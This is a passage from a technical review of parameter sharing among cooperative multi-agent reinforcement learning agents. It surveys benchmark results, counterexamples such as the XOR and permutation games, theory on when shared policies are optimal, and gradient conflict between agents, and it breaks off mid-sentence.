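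Other explanations are possible. SEAC's networks start from different random parameters, so its agents also explore in more varied ways, which could raise returns without improving coordination. Christianos and colleagues also tuned the training settings only for IAC in the warehouse and then used them for all three learners, so the settings may have suited the shared network less well.

Giving a critic access to every agent's data did not have the same effect as SEAC. MADDPG, which uses centralised critics, matched SEAC at catching prey but made no deliveries in either warehouse task. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute MADDPG's poor results in grid worlds to the approximation it needs for discrete actions, which may also explain its failure in the warehouse tasks.

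### Agents that improve at different rates

With separate networks, one agent often starts to improve before the others. Christianos and colleagues plotted the best and worst robots in the larger warehouse and found that IAC's robots improved late and at different rates, and that the slowest learner also finished with the lowest return. They describe how a fast learner, or a slow one, can hold back the rest of the team:

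- In the warehouse, a robot that has learned to deliver may fulfil all the requests itself, which leaves the others even fewer chances to earn a reward.
- In foraging, an agent that is ahead learns to collect the food it can lift alone, because its teammates are still wandering about and can't help with heavier items.
- In the hunting task, at least two predators must reach the prey together, so a skilled predator earns nothing while its teammates are unskilled.
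- In StarCraft, a marine whose teammates don't fight loses every battle and may wrongly learn that running away is better than fighting.

A shared network keeps some agents from falling behind others, since every update changes all the agents' policies at once. SEAC's agents improve at similar rates because they train on the same experience.

Christianos and colleagues conjecture that SEAC reaches higher returns because it keeps the agents learning at a similar pace. Their main experiment can't isolate this effect, because SEAC also gives each agent $N$ times as much data. Their Q-learning variant comes closer to isolating it. In ordinary independent Q-learning, each agent samples a batch from its own stored experience. In the shared version, all agents learn from the same batch, which is no larger but draws equally from each agent's experience. The agents therefore learn at a similar pace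 without receiving more data per update. Christianos and colleagues tested this variant on one warehouse task and one foraging task. Average returns rose considerably in foraging but hardly changed in the warehouse, where the main effect was less variation between runs.

This suggests that the extra data explains much of SEAC's gain in the warehouse. The evidence is indirect, though, because Q-learning differs from actor-critic in other ways. In particular, it already reuses each agent's old experience many times, so extra experience may help it less.

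### Nine algorithms with and without sharing

Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, comparing separate networks to full sharing with agent ID, using five seeds each. They scaled each task's returns to between 0 and 1 and averaged them by environment. Sharing had higher average returns in every environment except the matrix games, but they write that the averages "do not seem statistically significant".

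Such averages can hide large effects, because several of the algorithms learned almost nothing in the warehouse with or without parameter sharing, and most solved the easiest foraging tasks either way. The results for individual algorithms are more informative. In the table, IA2C is independent actor-critic with the usual A2C additions, and the figures are the highest average returns during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

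| Task | IA2C, separate | IA2C, shared | IPPO, separate | IPPO, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small warehouse, two robots | 5.6 ± 1.7 | 8.2 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 4.0 | 20.2 ± 1.8 |
| Small warehouse, four robots | 18.0 ± 5.9 | 26.3 ± 4.6 | 14.1 ± 5.2 | 31.8 ± 10.7 |
| Larger warehouse, four robots | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 6.5 ± 1.2 | 5.8 ± 0.4 | 19.8 ± 3.1 |
| Foraging 15×15, three agents | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.12 | 0.77 ± 0.08 |
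| Foraging 8×8, two agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the larger warehouse, sharing doubled IA2C's return and more than tripled IPPO's, and the confidence intervals are far apart. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that sharing helps more when rewards are sparser, as in tasks with bigger grids or fewer agents. The table supports this for bigger grids, but the evidence for fewer agents is weaker, because the proportional gain in the small warehouse was about the same with two robots as with four. A smaller team receives rewards less often but also has less experience to pool, and these effects may roughly cancel out.

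Papoudakis and colleagues also report the average return over all evaluations during training, which depends on how early an algorithm starts to do well. In a foraging task with four agents and three items, IA2C eventually reached a return of 0.99 with or without parameter sharing. Its average over training was 0.89 with sharing and 0.81 without, so in this task sharing sped up learning but did not change the final result.

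COMA, however, did better with separate networks in several tasks. In one of them, two agents with a limited view had to lift all the food together, and COMA collected 92% of the food with separate networks and 45% with a shared one.

The results for the larger warehouse seem to contradict the SEAC experiments, where the shared network did worse than IAC with the same number of robots. The two studies differed in at least three ways. Papoudakis and colleagues gave the shared network an agent ID, so the robots could behave differently from one another. They used a team reward, which makes it harder for a robot with its own network to learn from a delivery. They also trained for 40 million steps, while the SEAC curves for this warehouse run to about 140 million, and a shorter run will favour a shared network if it learns early and then levels off. Neither study varied these factors one at a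 time, so it isn't clear which reversed the result.

### Coloured shelves and mixed armies

In 2021, Christianos and colleagues compared separate and shared networks in the coloured warehouse, using robots of two colours that did not observe their own colour. The table gives the best returns, summed over all robots, with standard deviations across seeds. It also includes MMM2, a StarCraft map where seven marines, two marauders and a healing unit called a medivac fight for a common reward.

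| Task | Separate networks | Full sharing | Full sharing with agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured warehouse, 4 robots | 2.93 ± 2.25 | 0.57 ± 0.28 | 2.42 ± 3.52 |
| Coloured warehouse, 8 robots | 0.28 ± 0.28 | 0.55 ± 0.40 | 10.35 ± 8.65 |
| Coloured warehouse, 16 robots | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 1.03 ± 0.64 | 21.30 ± 15.13 |
| StarCraft MMM2, 10 units | 72.32 ± 15.00 | 128.75 ± 18.37 | 168.39 ± 29.99 |

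Eight robots with separate networks earned almost nothing, even though each robot could specialise. Robots that fully shared a network without an ID did little better, because they could not tell which shelves would earn them a reward. With an ID, the shared network could tell the robots apart while still learning from all their experience, and they earned 10.35. Christianos and colleagues explain that sharing combined the robots' rare rewards into a useful learning signal. A delivery by a red robot can help a blue one learn, since much of the skill, such as carrying a shelf to the workstation, is the same for both.

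But the results with an ID are unreliable. With eight robots, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so some runs must have done far worse than others. With four robots, sharing with an ID had no advantage over separate networks. The average return per robot was 0.6 in the team of four and about 1.3 in the larger teams, which fits the idea that pooling helps more in larger teams.

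Christianos and colleagues were surprised that full sharing beat separate networks on MMM2 even without an ID, and after they had made sure that the observations did not reveal which unit was which. They suggest that the units need to act in similar ways, such as attacking the same target, and that sharing helps divide the credit for a common reward.

A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose ten units are in similar situations, and each attacks or retreats with probability 0.5. Six attack, four retreat, and the team does better than expected, so every unit has an advantage of 1. With separate networks, the four units that retreated become more likely to retreat. With a shared network, the contributions to the gradient sum to $6 \times 0.5 - 4 \times 0.5 = 1$, so all ten units become slightly more likely to attack. If attacking is better, teams will tend to do better when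 more of their units attack, and the shared network can learn from this. A separate network is trained only on its own unit's choices, so it needs many more battles to detect the same pattern.

Papoudakis and colleagues found a similar difference on MMM2, where MAPPO won 73% of battles with a shared network and none with separate ones.

### Running times

Sharing parameters among ten agents reduces computing time because all ten observations can be handled as one batch and there is only one set of parameters to update instead of ten. The arithmetic needed to choose actions stays the same, since each observation still has to pass through a network of the same size.

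How much time this saves depends on the size of the team and the speed of the simulator. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, which had teams of two to ten, training took only slightly more processor time without sharing. Christianos and colleagues tested larger teams. With 30 agents in blind-particle spread, using one network for each group of similar agents took little more than half as long per training step as using separate networks, and a single shared network was faster still. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also found separate networks much slower in simulated football, and therefore judged them less suitable for large-scale training (*Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*).

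SEAC offers no saving of this kind, because it keeps all the separate networks and trains each on more data. In the original experiments it took 0.4% to 3.9% longer than IAC. The increase was small partly because the simulator took up much of the time, and it was smallest in StarCraft, which had the slowest simulator. It would be larger in large teams, because the number of samples SEAC processes grows with the square of the number of agents. Four agents that each learn from all four agents' data process 16 samples per step. With 200 agents, SEAC would process 40,000 samples per step, while a single shared network would process 200.

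Having fewer parameters may also reduce the amount of data needed for learning. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) analyses this with covering numbers, which measure how many policies it takes to approximate every policy in a class to a given accuracy. Sharing can reduce the effective size of the class but never increase it. In this analysis, that lowers the number of samples the theory requires only by constant factors. Whether learning with several agents needs less data than learning with one still depends on the task's structure, such as whether the subtasks are independent or must follow one another.

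### When the speed-up shrinks or disappears

Pooling adds little when each agent already has plenty of informative data, which may explain the football results of Song and colleagues. In the small scenarios, with two or three learning players, separate networks did slightly better in some cases and needed fewer steps for many algorithms. They did worse on average in the counterattack scenarios, which have full teams. Song and colleagues collected 80 episodes of up to 400 steps for each update, so a player with its own network could learn from up to 32,000 transitions per update, compared with 20 in the SEAC experiments. Their main comparison also rewarded moving the ball towards the opponent's goal, which made useful signals common. With only two or three players, pooling probably reduced noise too little to matter.

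The benefit of sharing also depends on the learning algorithm. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added shared experience to three actor-critic algorithms, in tasks where each action has adjustable numerical parameters. Sharing helped Greedy Actor-Critic more than it helped Soft Actor-Critic or Truncated Quantile Critics. A moderate number of agents gave the best balance between learning performance and computation.

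The advantage of sharing can disappear when agents need different policies. In *Prism* (2026), full sharing beat separate networks in SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft battles with more randomness, because the agents learned more from the same amount of experience. Separate networks did better in multi-agent MuJoCo, where agents control different joints of one body.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested parameter sharing in 18 tasks based on robotic hands, drones, traffic and power grids. They trained MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO and measured performance under normal conditions, under disturbances such as noisy observations, and during recovery from those disturbances. Sharing often lowered all three measures, and the overall effect was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). They also ran tests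 on common benchmarks and found that sharing helped only in StarCraft.

Li and colleagues accept that sharing makes better use of experience, but argue that it prevents agents from learning what is specific to them. They point to the traffic and power grid tasks, where different locations need different strategies. Their average may overstate the harm for other algorithms, because HAPPO updates agents in turn, which is known to make it perform worse under full sharing. In a follow-up analysis of how the training settings interact, sharing helped when the agents were homogeneous ($p < 0.05$). Li and colleagues recommend sharing for such teams and advise against it for heterogeneous ones.

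## Which tasks one shared policy can solve

When agents share all parameters and have no ID, two agents with identical histories always have the same action probabilities, no matter how well they are trained. Depending on the task, this restriction may not reduce the reward the team can achieve at all, or may eliminate nearly all of it.

### Homogeneous Markov games

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, describe a class of cooperative games in which, they argue, sharing never lowers the best achievable return. They write the state as a list of local states, $s = (s^1, \dots, s^N)$, with one entry for each agent. Let $M$ be any reordering of the agents. A game belongs to the class if it meets three conditions:

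- All agents have the same set of actions and the same set of possible local states.
- Renumbering the agents changes nothing except the numbering, so $P(Ms' \mid Ms, Ma) = P(s' \mid s, a)$ and $R(Ms, Ma) = M R(s, a)$, where $R$ lists the agents' individual rewards.
- Each agent $i$ observes the full state through a one-to-one function $o^i$, and renumbering the agents renumbers their observations in the same way.

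Their theorem is that in such a game, the best single policy $\pi(a^i \mid o^i(s))$ achieves as high a return as the best set of separate policies. Agents can still behave differently because each one observes the state from its own position. In cooperative navigation, for example, $N$ agents must cover $N$ landmarks. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and other agents. One policy can therefore send agents in different places to different landmarks.

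The proof starts from an optimal set of separate policies and swaps the local states of agents $i$ and $j$. Each agent now faces the situation the other faced before, so there should be an optimal joint policy in which $j$ does what $i$ did. Their observations have swapped too, so both agents respond to the same observation in the same way and can share one policy.

This argument fails in a one-step game where two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game. Suppose both agents have the same, single local state. The game then meets all three conditions: the agents have the same actions, swapping them changes no reward, and the observation functions are one-to-one because there is only one state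 to observe. But if a shared policy chooses 1 with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5, while separate policies can earn 1.

The theorem is therefore too strong as stated. Swapping two agents with the same local state leaves the state unchanged, so the proof requires an optimal policy in which both agents act alike in that state, and the XOR game has no such policy.

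The result holds if no two agents ever have the same local state. Every agent can then sort the local states, look up the best joint action for the sorted list, and take the action listed for its own local state. This works even if observations don't number the teammates. With three or more agents, two states that differ only in which teammate is which then produce the same observation, so the third condition has to allow for this.

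In navigation with random starting positions, two agents almost never have the same local state. In dispersion, all the agents start from the same spot, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one shared policy can solve the task.

Chen and colleagues themselves use distinct local states in a small experiment. They give agent $i$ the fixed number $\cos\left(\frac{i-1}{N-1}\pi\right)$, which runs from 1 for the first agent to −1 for the last and effectively serves as an agent ID. They reward agents with positive numbers and agents with negative numbers for opposite actions. Teams of 10 and 50 agents learned the task, slightly faster when they averaged their policy parameters after each update.

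They also count StarCraft battles with a single type of unit and team sports without goalkeepers as homogeneous, but not battles between mixed armies or multi-agent MuJoCo. This classification is only a rough guide for StarCraft, because the theorem assumes that agents observe the full state and StarCraft units do not.

### How much a random choice can recover

In the XOR game, a shared policy does best by tossing a coin. Kuba and colleagues show how badly a shared policy can do in a larger team. Their game has one step and an even number $n$ of agents, who each choose 0 or 1. The team receives a reward of 1 if the first $n/2$ agents all choose 0 and the rest all choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

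Let $\theta$ be the probability that the shared policy chooses 0. Each of the two rewarded combinations has $n/2$ zeros and $n/2$ ones, so the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} = 2\,\big(\theta(1-\theta)\big)^{n/2}$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it equals $1/4$. The best shared policy therefore earns $2 \times (1/4)^{n/2} = 2/2^n$, whereas separate policies earn 1.

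This game rewards the team only if half of the agents choose 0 and they are the right half. If the team instead receives 1 for any even split, the number of rewarded combinations rises from 2 to $\binom{n}{n/2}$. Each one still has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, so the best shared policy is again to choose each action with probability $1/2$, which gives an expected reward of $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$.

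| Agents | Named halves | Any even split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.0078 (1/128) | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0.20 |

For large teams, the last column is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so quadrupling the team only about halves the reward. The exponential loss in this game therefore comes from requiring specific agents to take specific actions. With four or more agents, the version with this requirement also falls outside the class of homogeneous games, because swapping agents 2 and 3 turns the rewarded combination 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, which gets no reward. The version that rewards any even split treats all agents alike, but a shared policy still loses most of the reward when their local states are identical.

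To support their result, Kuba and colleagues trained HATRPO, their sequential trust region method, with and without shared parameters on two multi-agent MuJoCo tasks. Sharing lowered the final return, and lowered it more with six agents than with two. This is weak evidence about what a shared policy can express, because sharing also breaks HATRPO's guarantee of improvement and, they report, makes training noisier.

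### Why the coin toss is hard to recognise as a failure

A team whose agents choose at random may appear to have found the best solution. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If both taxis choose by tossing a coin, they earn 1.5 on average. If one taxi keeps tossing its coin, the average stays at 1.5 whatever the other does, so neither can gain by changing alone.

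In any game where all players receive the same payoff, suppose interchangeable players share a strategy and no small change to that shared strategy improves the payoff. Then, provably, no single player can gain by switching to any other strategy. Testing whether one agent could do better by changing its strategy alone will therefore never reveal what the team loses by sharing.

The taxis can improve only by changing together in opposite directions. If one goes to work with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, the expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a shared optimum is unstable against joint changes like this one exactly when it involves randomising. A shared policy cannot make such a change because it gives both taxis the same probability.

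Splitting up by chance isn't always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots choose between actions a, b and c. They earn 1 if all choose a, and $1 + \epsilon$ if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. A shared policy has the best chance of earning the higher reward if it chooses b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, but then exactly one robot chooses b only 39% of the time. Unless $\epsilon$ is larger than about 1.58, the robots do better if they all choose a. When $\epsilon$ is small, the team earns only $\epsilon$ less with a shared policy than with separate ones.

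### Convex problems and very large teams

Control theorists have studied the same question for teams of interchangeable agents. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time*, consider agents that minimise a common cost while each observes only its own state. They prove that if the problem is convex and no agent's actions affect another agent's state, some optimal solution gives every agent the same policy.

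A one-step example shows why convexity matters. Suppose two pumps must together deliver 10 litres, and the cost is the sum of their squared flows. If flows of 4 and 6 were optimal, then 6 and 4 would be too, since the pumps are interchangeable. Averaging the two gives 5 and 5, which under a convex cost can cost no more than either. Here the average lowers the cost from 52 to 50. The XOR game allows only the actions 0 and 1, so its solutions cannot be averaged this way. If each agent tosses a coin instead, they sometimes produce the losing combinations 0, 0 and 1, 1.

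For finite teams with non-convex problems, Sanjari and colleagues can guarantee only an optimal solution that is *exchangeable*, meaning that renumbering the agents doesn't change the probabilities of their joint behaviour. For example, a lottery that gives one of two agents action 0 and the other action 1, and is equally likely to give either agent action 0, is exchangeable, but the agents can't reproduce it by drawing independently from one policy.

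In very large teams, however, a shared policy is nearly optimal under their assumptions, even for non-convex problems. In their model, agents affect one another only through the overall distribution of states and actions. Suppose 100 robots should divide evenly between two depots, and the reward falls steadily from 1 for an even split to 0 when they all go to the same depot. If each robot picks a depot by tossing a coin, the team earns 0.92 on average, and with 10,000 robots it earns 0.992. This works only if the reward changes gradually. If only an exact split earns a reward, 100 robots earn 0.08 on average, and larger teams earn less.

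### What lets agents take different roles

Giving the shared policy each agent's ID removes the limit. In both versions of the half-and-half game, the policy can then assign 0 to the first $n/2$ IDs and 1 to the rest, and earn the full reward. The lookup proof by Terry and colleagues extends this to any set of individual policies.

IDs can also help in tasks that don't obviously call for different roles. Fu and colleagues trained PPO on a StarCraft map where five identical marines face six. The median win rate was 35% with full sharing, 89% with full sharing plus an ID, and 44% with separate networks. The ID cannot have helped only by allowing more policies, because separate networks can express any division of roles and still won less often. It probably also made good policies easier to learn.

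*Differing observations* can replace an ID if the agents can learn enough about one another from them. Suppose eight agents stand at different points on a line and can all see each other. The four furthest to the left can choose 0 and the others 1, which always gives an even split. If their positions are random, this rule satisfies the version with named halves only 2 times in 70, because the agents can tell each other apart by position but not by the names that determine the reward. Private random numbers would not help in a one-step game, since a policy can already randomise.

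Memory helps when a task lasts several steps, because random choices give agents different histories. Suppose the XOR game lasts ten steps, and after each step the agents see whether their choices differed. They can share the rule "toss a coin until the choices differ, then keep repeating your last choice". They lose one step on average before they succeed, so they earn about 9 out of 10, compared with 5 for a policy without memory. If they never find out whether their choices differed, memory doesn't help, because their choices at each step are still independent draws from the same probabilities and they can't earn more than 5 on average.

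The environment can also preserve the result of a random choice. Fu and colleagues built a grid game called Bridge, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places. One has to step aside while the other crosses, and the penalty for each step grows with the agents' distance from their goals. A shared policy without agent IDs scored −0.64 on average over three runs, while a shared policy with IDs and separate policies both reached the optimum of −0.48. Once one agent has stepped aside, the agents' positions differ, so a shared policy can treat them differently, but settling who steps aside may take time.

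*Acting in sequence* makes randomness unnecessary. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice before it acts, both can follow the rule "choose 0 if nobody has chosen yet, otherwise choose the action that is missing". Fu and colleagues call such policies auto-regressive and write them as

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a^i \mid o^i, a^1, \dots, a^{i-1})$$

The price is that agents need an agreed order and must communicate their actions at every step, so execution is no longer fully decentralised.

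### The permutation game

Fu and colleagues extend the XOR game to $n$ agents with $n$ actions each. The team receives 1 if every agent chooses a different action and 0 otherwise. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward.

For a shared policy with action probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each of the $n!$ ways for the agents to choose different actions has probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. This product is largest when all the probabilities are $1/n$, so the best shared policy has an expected reward of $n!/n^n$. That is 0.5 for two agents, 0.094 for four and 0.0024 for eight. The agents are interchangeable in this task, so an exponential loss doesn't require named roles. It occurs here because the number of roles grows with the team.

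Individual policies can easily solve the game by assigning one action to each agent. For two agents, Fu and colleagues also argue that ordinary policy gradient training with separate policies can find such a solution. They rely on earlier results showing that noisy gradient methods can escape points like the even coin toss, where the gradient is zero but a better solution is nearby. For policies with an ID, they cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, and give no separate proof. Like the lookup proof, this doesn't show whether training would find a solution.

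Their theorem about the $n$-agent game uses the entropy of the joint action to measure how many solutions a policy can cover. An optimal set of independent policies has entropy 0, while an optimal auto-regressive policy can have entropy $\log n!$, because it can choose all permutations equally often. The printed proof's example of an optimal independent policy is not a permutation for more than two agents, but the result is correct. Suppose agent 1 sometimes chose action 1 and sometimes action 2. Whenever it chose 1, another agent would have to choose 2. Since the agents draw independently, that agent and agent 1 would sometimes both choose 2, and the team would earn nothing. Each agent in an optimal independent team must therefore always choose one fixed action, so the entropy is 0.

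In experiments with four agents, individual policies always settled on one of the 24 solutions, while the auto-regressive policy learned all of them. Individual policies are enough if the team only needs the reward, since learning more solutions doesn't increase it.

### When a task rewards different behaviour

These games all require agents to act differently, but many tasks don't. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, ask which rewards make different behaviour worthwhile. In their model, $N$ agents divide their effort among $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij} \geq 0$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to at most 1. The team reward is

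$$R = U\big(T_1(r_{11}, \dots, r_{N1}),\; \dots,\; T_M(r_{1M}, \dots, r_{NM})\big)$$

The inner function $T_j$ turns the agents' efforts on task $j$ into a score for that task, and the outer function $U$ combines the scores. Both functions are symmetric in their inputs and never decrease when an input increases. The *heterogeneity gain* $\Delta R$ is the best reward the agents can earn with any division of effort, minus the best they can earn if they all divide their effort the same way.

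The gain depends on how $T$ and $U$ change when their inputs become more unequal but keep the same total. A function is *Schur-convex* if it never falls under such a change, and *Schur-concave* if it never rises. For example, the sum of squares is Schur-convex, and it is 1 for efforts of 1 and 0 but 0.5 for efforts of 0.5 and 0.5. The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, and it is 1 for the unequal efforts and about 1.41 for the equal ones.

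If all the inner functions are Schur-concave, $\Delta R$ is zero, because replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average effort on it makes all agents behave alike without lowering any task score. If the inner functions are strictly Schur-convex and $U$ strictly increases with every score, the same total effort on a task produces a higher score when it comes from fewer agents. $\Delta R$ is then positive, unless the only optimal shared behavior is for all agents to work on one task.

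Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the sum of the squared efforts spent on it, and the team reward is the sum of the square roots of the scores. Two specialists, one on each task, earn $\sqrt{1} + \sqrt{1} = 2$. If both agents split their effort evenly, each task scores 0.5 and the team earns 1.41. The team also earns 1.41 if both agents work only on task 1, or divide their effort in any other identical way, so the gain from specialising is 0.59. If the team reward were the sum of the scores, both agents could work on task 1 and earn 2, as much as the specialists, and the gain would be zero. Specialists are favoured when the inner function is convex, which rewards concentrated effort, and the outer function is concave, which penalises neglecting a task.

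The table gives the gain for two agents and two tasks under common ways of combining efforts. "Divisible effort" means an agent can split its effort between tasks, and "one task each" means it must choose one.

| Score of a task | Team reward | Gain, divisible effort | Gain, one task each |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest effort | lowest score | 0.5 | 1 |
| highest effort | average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
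| average effort | lowest score | 0 | 0.5 |
| average effort | average score | 0 | 0 |
| lowest effort | any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| any of the three | highest score | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, every task needs at least one agent, as when robots must cover all the goals. A lowest-effort score describes work that needs every agent, such as moving a load that only the whole team can lift, so the team gains nothing by splitting up.

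These figures measure the reward lost when agents behave identically, which can be more than the reward lost when they share a policy. The top row with one task each is the XOR game in another form. If both agents choose the same task, they earn 0, so the gain from behaving differently is 1. If they share a policy that picks each task with probability 0.5, they earn 0.5 on average, so they lose only 0.5 by sharing.

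The same distinction matters in level-based foraging. Amir and colleagues calculate that if one agent can lift any item alone, three agents that behave alike can collect only one of three items at a time. But agents in different places can use the same network and still go to different items. In the Colonel Blotto game, a team distributes troops over several battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so the team gains nothing from giving its commanders different strategies.

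### Testing the curvature condition

Amir and colleagues trained teams with separate networks and teams with one shared network, and measured the gain from separate networks as the difference in reward. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the measured gains matched the theory exactly when each agent had to choose one task. When agents could divide their effort among tasks, the two positive gains were 0.69 and 0.72, slightly below the predicted 0.75. In the two-agent version of the XOR-like case, the measured gain was 1, so the team with the shared network received no reward, although choosing actions by coin toss would have given it 0.5 on average. This may be because the evaluation used each agent's most likely action instead of a random draw.

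They then tested rewards of the same form in longer tasks on the VMAS simulator.

| Score of a task and team reward | Reaching goals | Tag | Football drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest effort, lowest score | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| highest effort, average score | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| average effort, average score | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

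In the goal task, an agent's effort depended on how close it was to each of two goals. Agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one each. In tag, two chasers pursued two runaways, and a chaser's effort on a runaway counted as 1 once it had caught that runaway. The middle result for tag is too variable to count as support for the theory. In the football drill, one agent had to attack the ball and the other had to block an opponent. Only part of the football reward had the form that the theory covers, but the theory still predicted which versions would favour separate networks.

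The measured gain from using separate networks was sometimes clearly negative, although in theory it cannot be when agents behave optimally. In one test with eight agents and eight tasks, agents were rewarded only if they all chose the same task, and separate networks scored 0.75 lower than the shared one. Agents with separate networks took longer to settle on the same task, and Amir and colleagues found that the difference shrank towards zero with more training.

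They also let a search algorithm design the reward. The functions $T$ and $U$ each had a parameter that moved them smoothly from the minimum through the average to the maximum. The algorithm used gradients through the simulator to widen the gap between separate and shared networks. Starting from averages for both functions, it made $T$ convex and $U$ concave, as the theory predicts. It reached the same result in three runs that started with $T$ concave and $U$ convex.

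The theory covers only rewards, so it does not consider cases where agents need different behaviour because of how the environment changes, as on a narrow bridge. A positive gain also does not mean that agents need separate networks. In a final experiment with the goal task, agents had a sensor that detected nearby teammates. Separate networks had their usual advantage when the sensor's range was zero, but the advantage shrank as the range increased to 0.35, because agents with the same network could detect each other and head for different goals.

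## Why agents with IDs still fail to specialise

A shared network that receives agent IDs can in principle represent any set of roles, and it sometimes learns them. In the Bridge game, agents with IDs learned to swap places just as well as agents with separate networks. In other tasks, agents with IDs do much worse than agents with separate networks, even though a good shared policy exists. Either the shared network is too small to represent all the roles, or something in training prevents it from learning them.

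### Bigger networks in blind-particle spread

Blind-particle spread is easy for an agent with its own network, because rewards are frequent and the agent only has to learn to head for the landmark of its own colour. Agents that share a network without IDs cannot tell which landmark is theirs, so they settle on a spot between the landmarks. The table gives the best returns in the 2021 experiments by Christianos and colleagues. Returns closer to zero are better. In the last two rows, each colour group also has its own kind of observation, as if the groups carried different sensors.

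| Team | Separate networks | Full sharing | Full sharing with agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −612 | −221 |
| 30 agents, 3 colours | −385 | −1,301 | −444 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 |
| 15 agents, 3 colours, different observations | −188 | −571 | −293 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, different observations | −398 | −1,423 | −948 |

IDs recover much of what full sharing loses, but the remaining gap grows with the number of roles. With 30 agents and one kind of observation, agents with IDs scored 59 lower than separate networks for three colours and 146 lower for five. When the groups also had different kinds of observation, the five-colour gap was 550. Tessera and colleagues reran the versions with one kind of observation and found a similar pattern. With 30 agents and three colours, the scores were −430 with IDs and −415 with separate networks, a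 difference within the range of error. With five colours, they were −835 and −403, although the runs with IDs varied widely.

To find out whether the shared network was too small, Christianos and colleagues trained ten agents with one to eight colours, using the version with different observations. With IDs, performance fell sharply from three colours on. They then widened the network's two layers from 128 units each for one colour to 236 for three and 401 for eight, so that the number of parameters grew roughly in proportion to the number of colours. The wider networks still failed to learn the task.

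Christianos and colleagues conjecture that agents interfere with one another's learning when they share parameters. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not measure the interference. They also tuned the training settings on only one task per environment, so the wider networks may have needed different settings. Each group also had its own kind of observation, so the network had to learn to handle several kinds of input as well as several roles.

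Tessera and colleagues found the same in dispersion with four agents. They enlarged the shared network to match their own method's parameter count, but it still did worse. Doubling the training of MAPPO with a shared actor to 40 million steps did not help either. But agents with IDs do not always fail when they need different behaviour. In navigation with different goals, teams of two and four agents with IDs did as well as teams with separate networks, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to the frequent rewards.

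### Gradient conflict

Researchers usually measure interference by comparing the agents' gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of agent $i$'s objective with respect to the shared parameters. The cosine similarity of two agents' gradients is

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two agents' gradients is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A negative value means the gradients conflict.

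Suppose a network has two parameters, and two agents have the gradients $g_1 = (1, 0.2)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.4)$. The inner product is $-0.8 + 0.08 = -0.72$ and the lengths are about 1.02 and 0.89, so the cosine is about −0.79. For a small step, an agent's gain is approximately the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the direction of the step. The table leaves out the learning rate.

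| Step direction | Gain of agent 1 | Gain of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1's gradient, (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | −0.72 |
| agent 2's gradient, (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.72 | 0.80 |
| sum of both, (0.2, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Both agents still improve under the shared update, but agent 1 keeps less than a third of the gain from its own step and agent 2 keeps a tenth. Doubling the length of agent 1's gradient would leave the cosine unchanged, but the shared update would then make agent 2 worse, with a gain of $0.80 - 1.44 = -0.64$.

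Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, give the general rule. With a summed update and learning rate $\eta$, agent $i$'s gain is approximately

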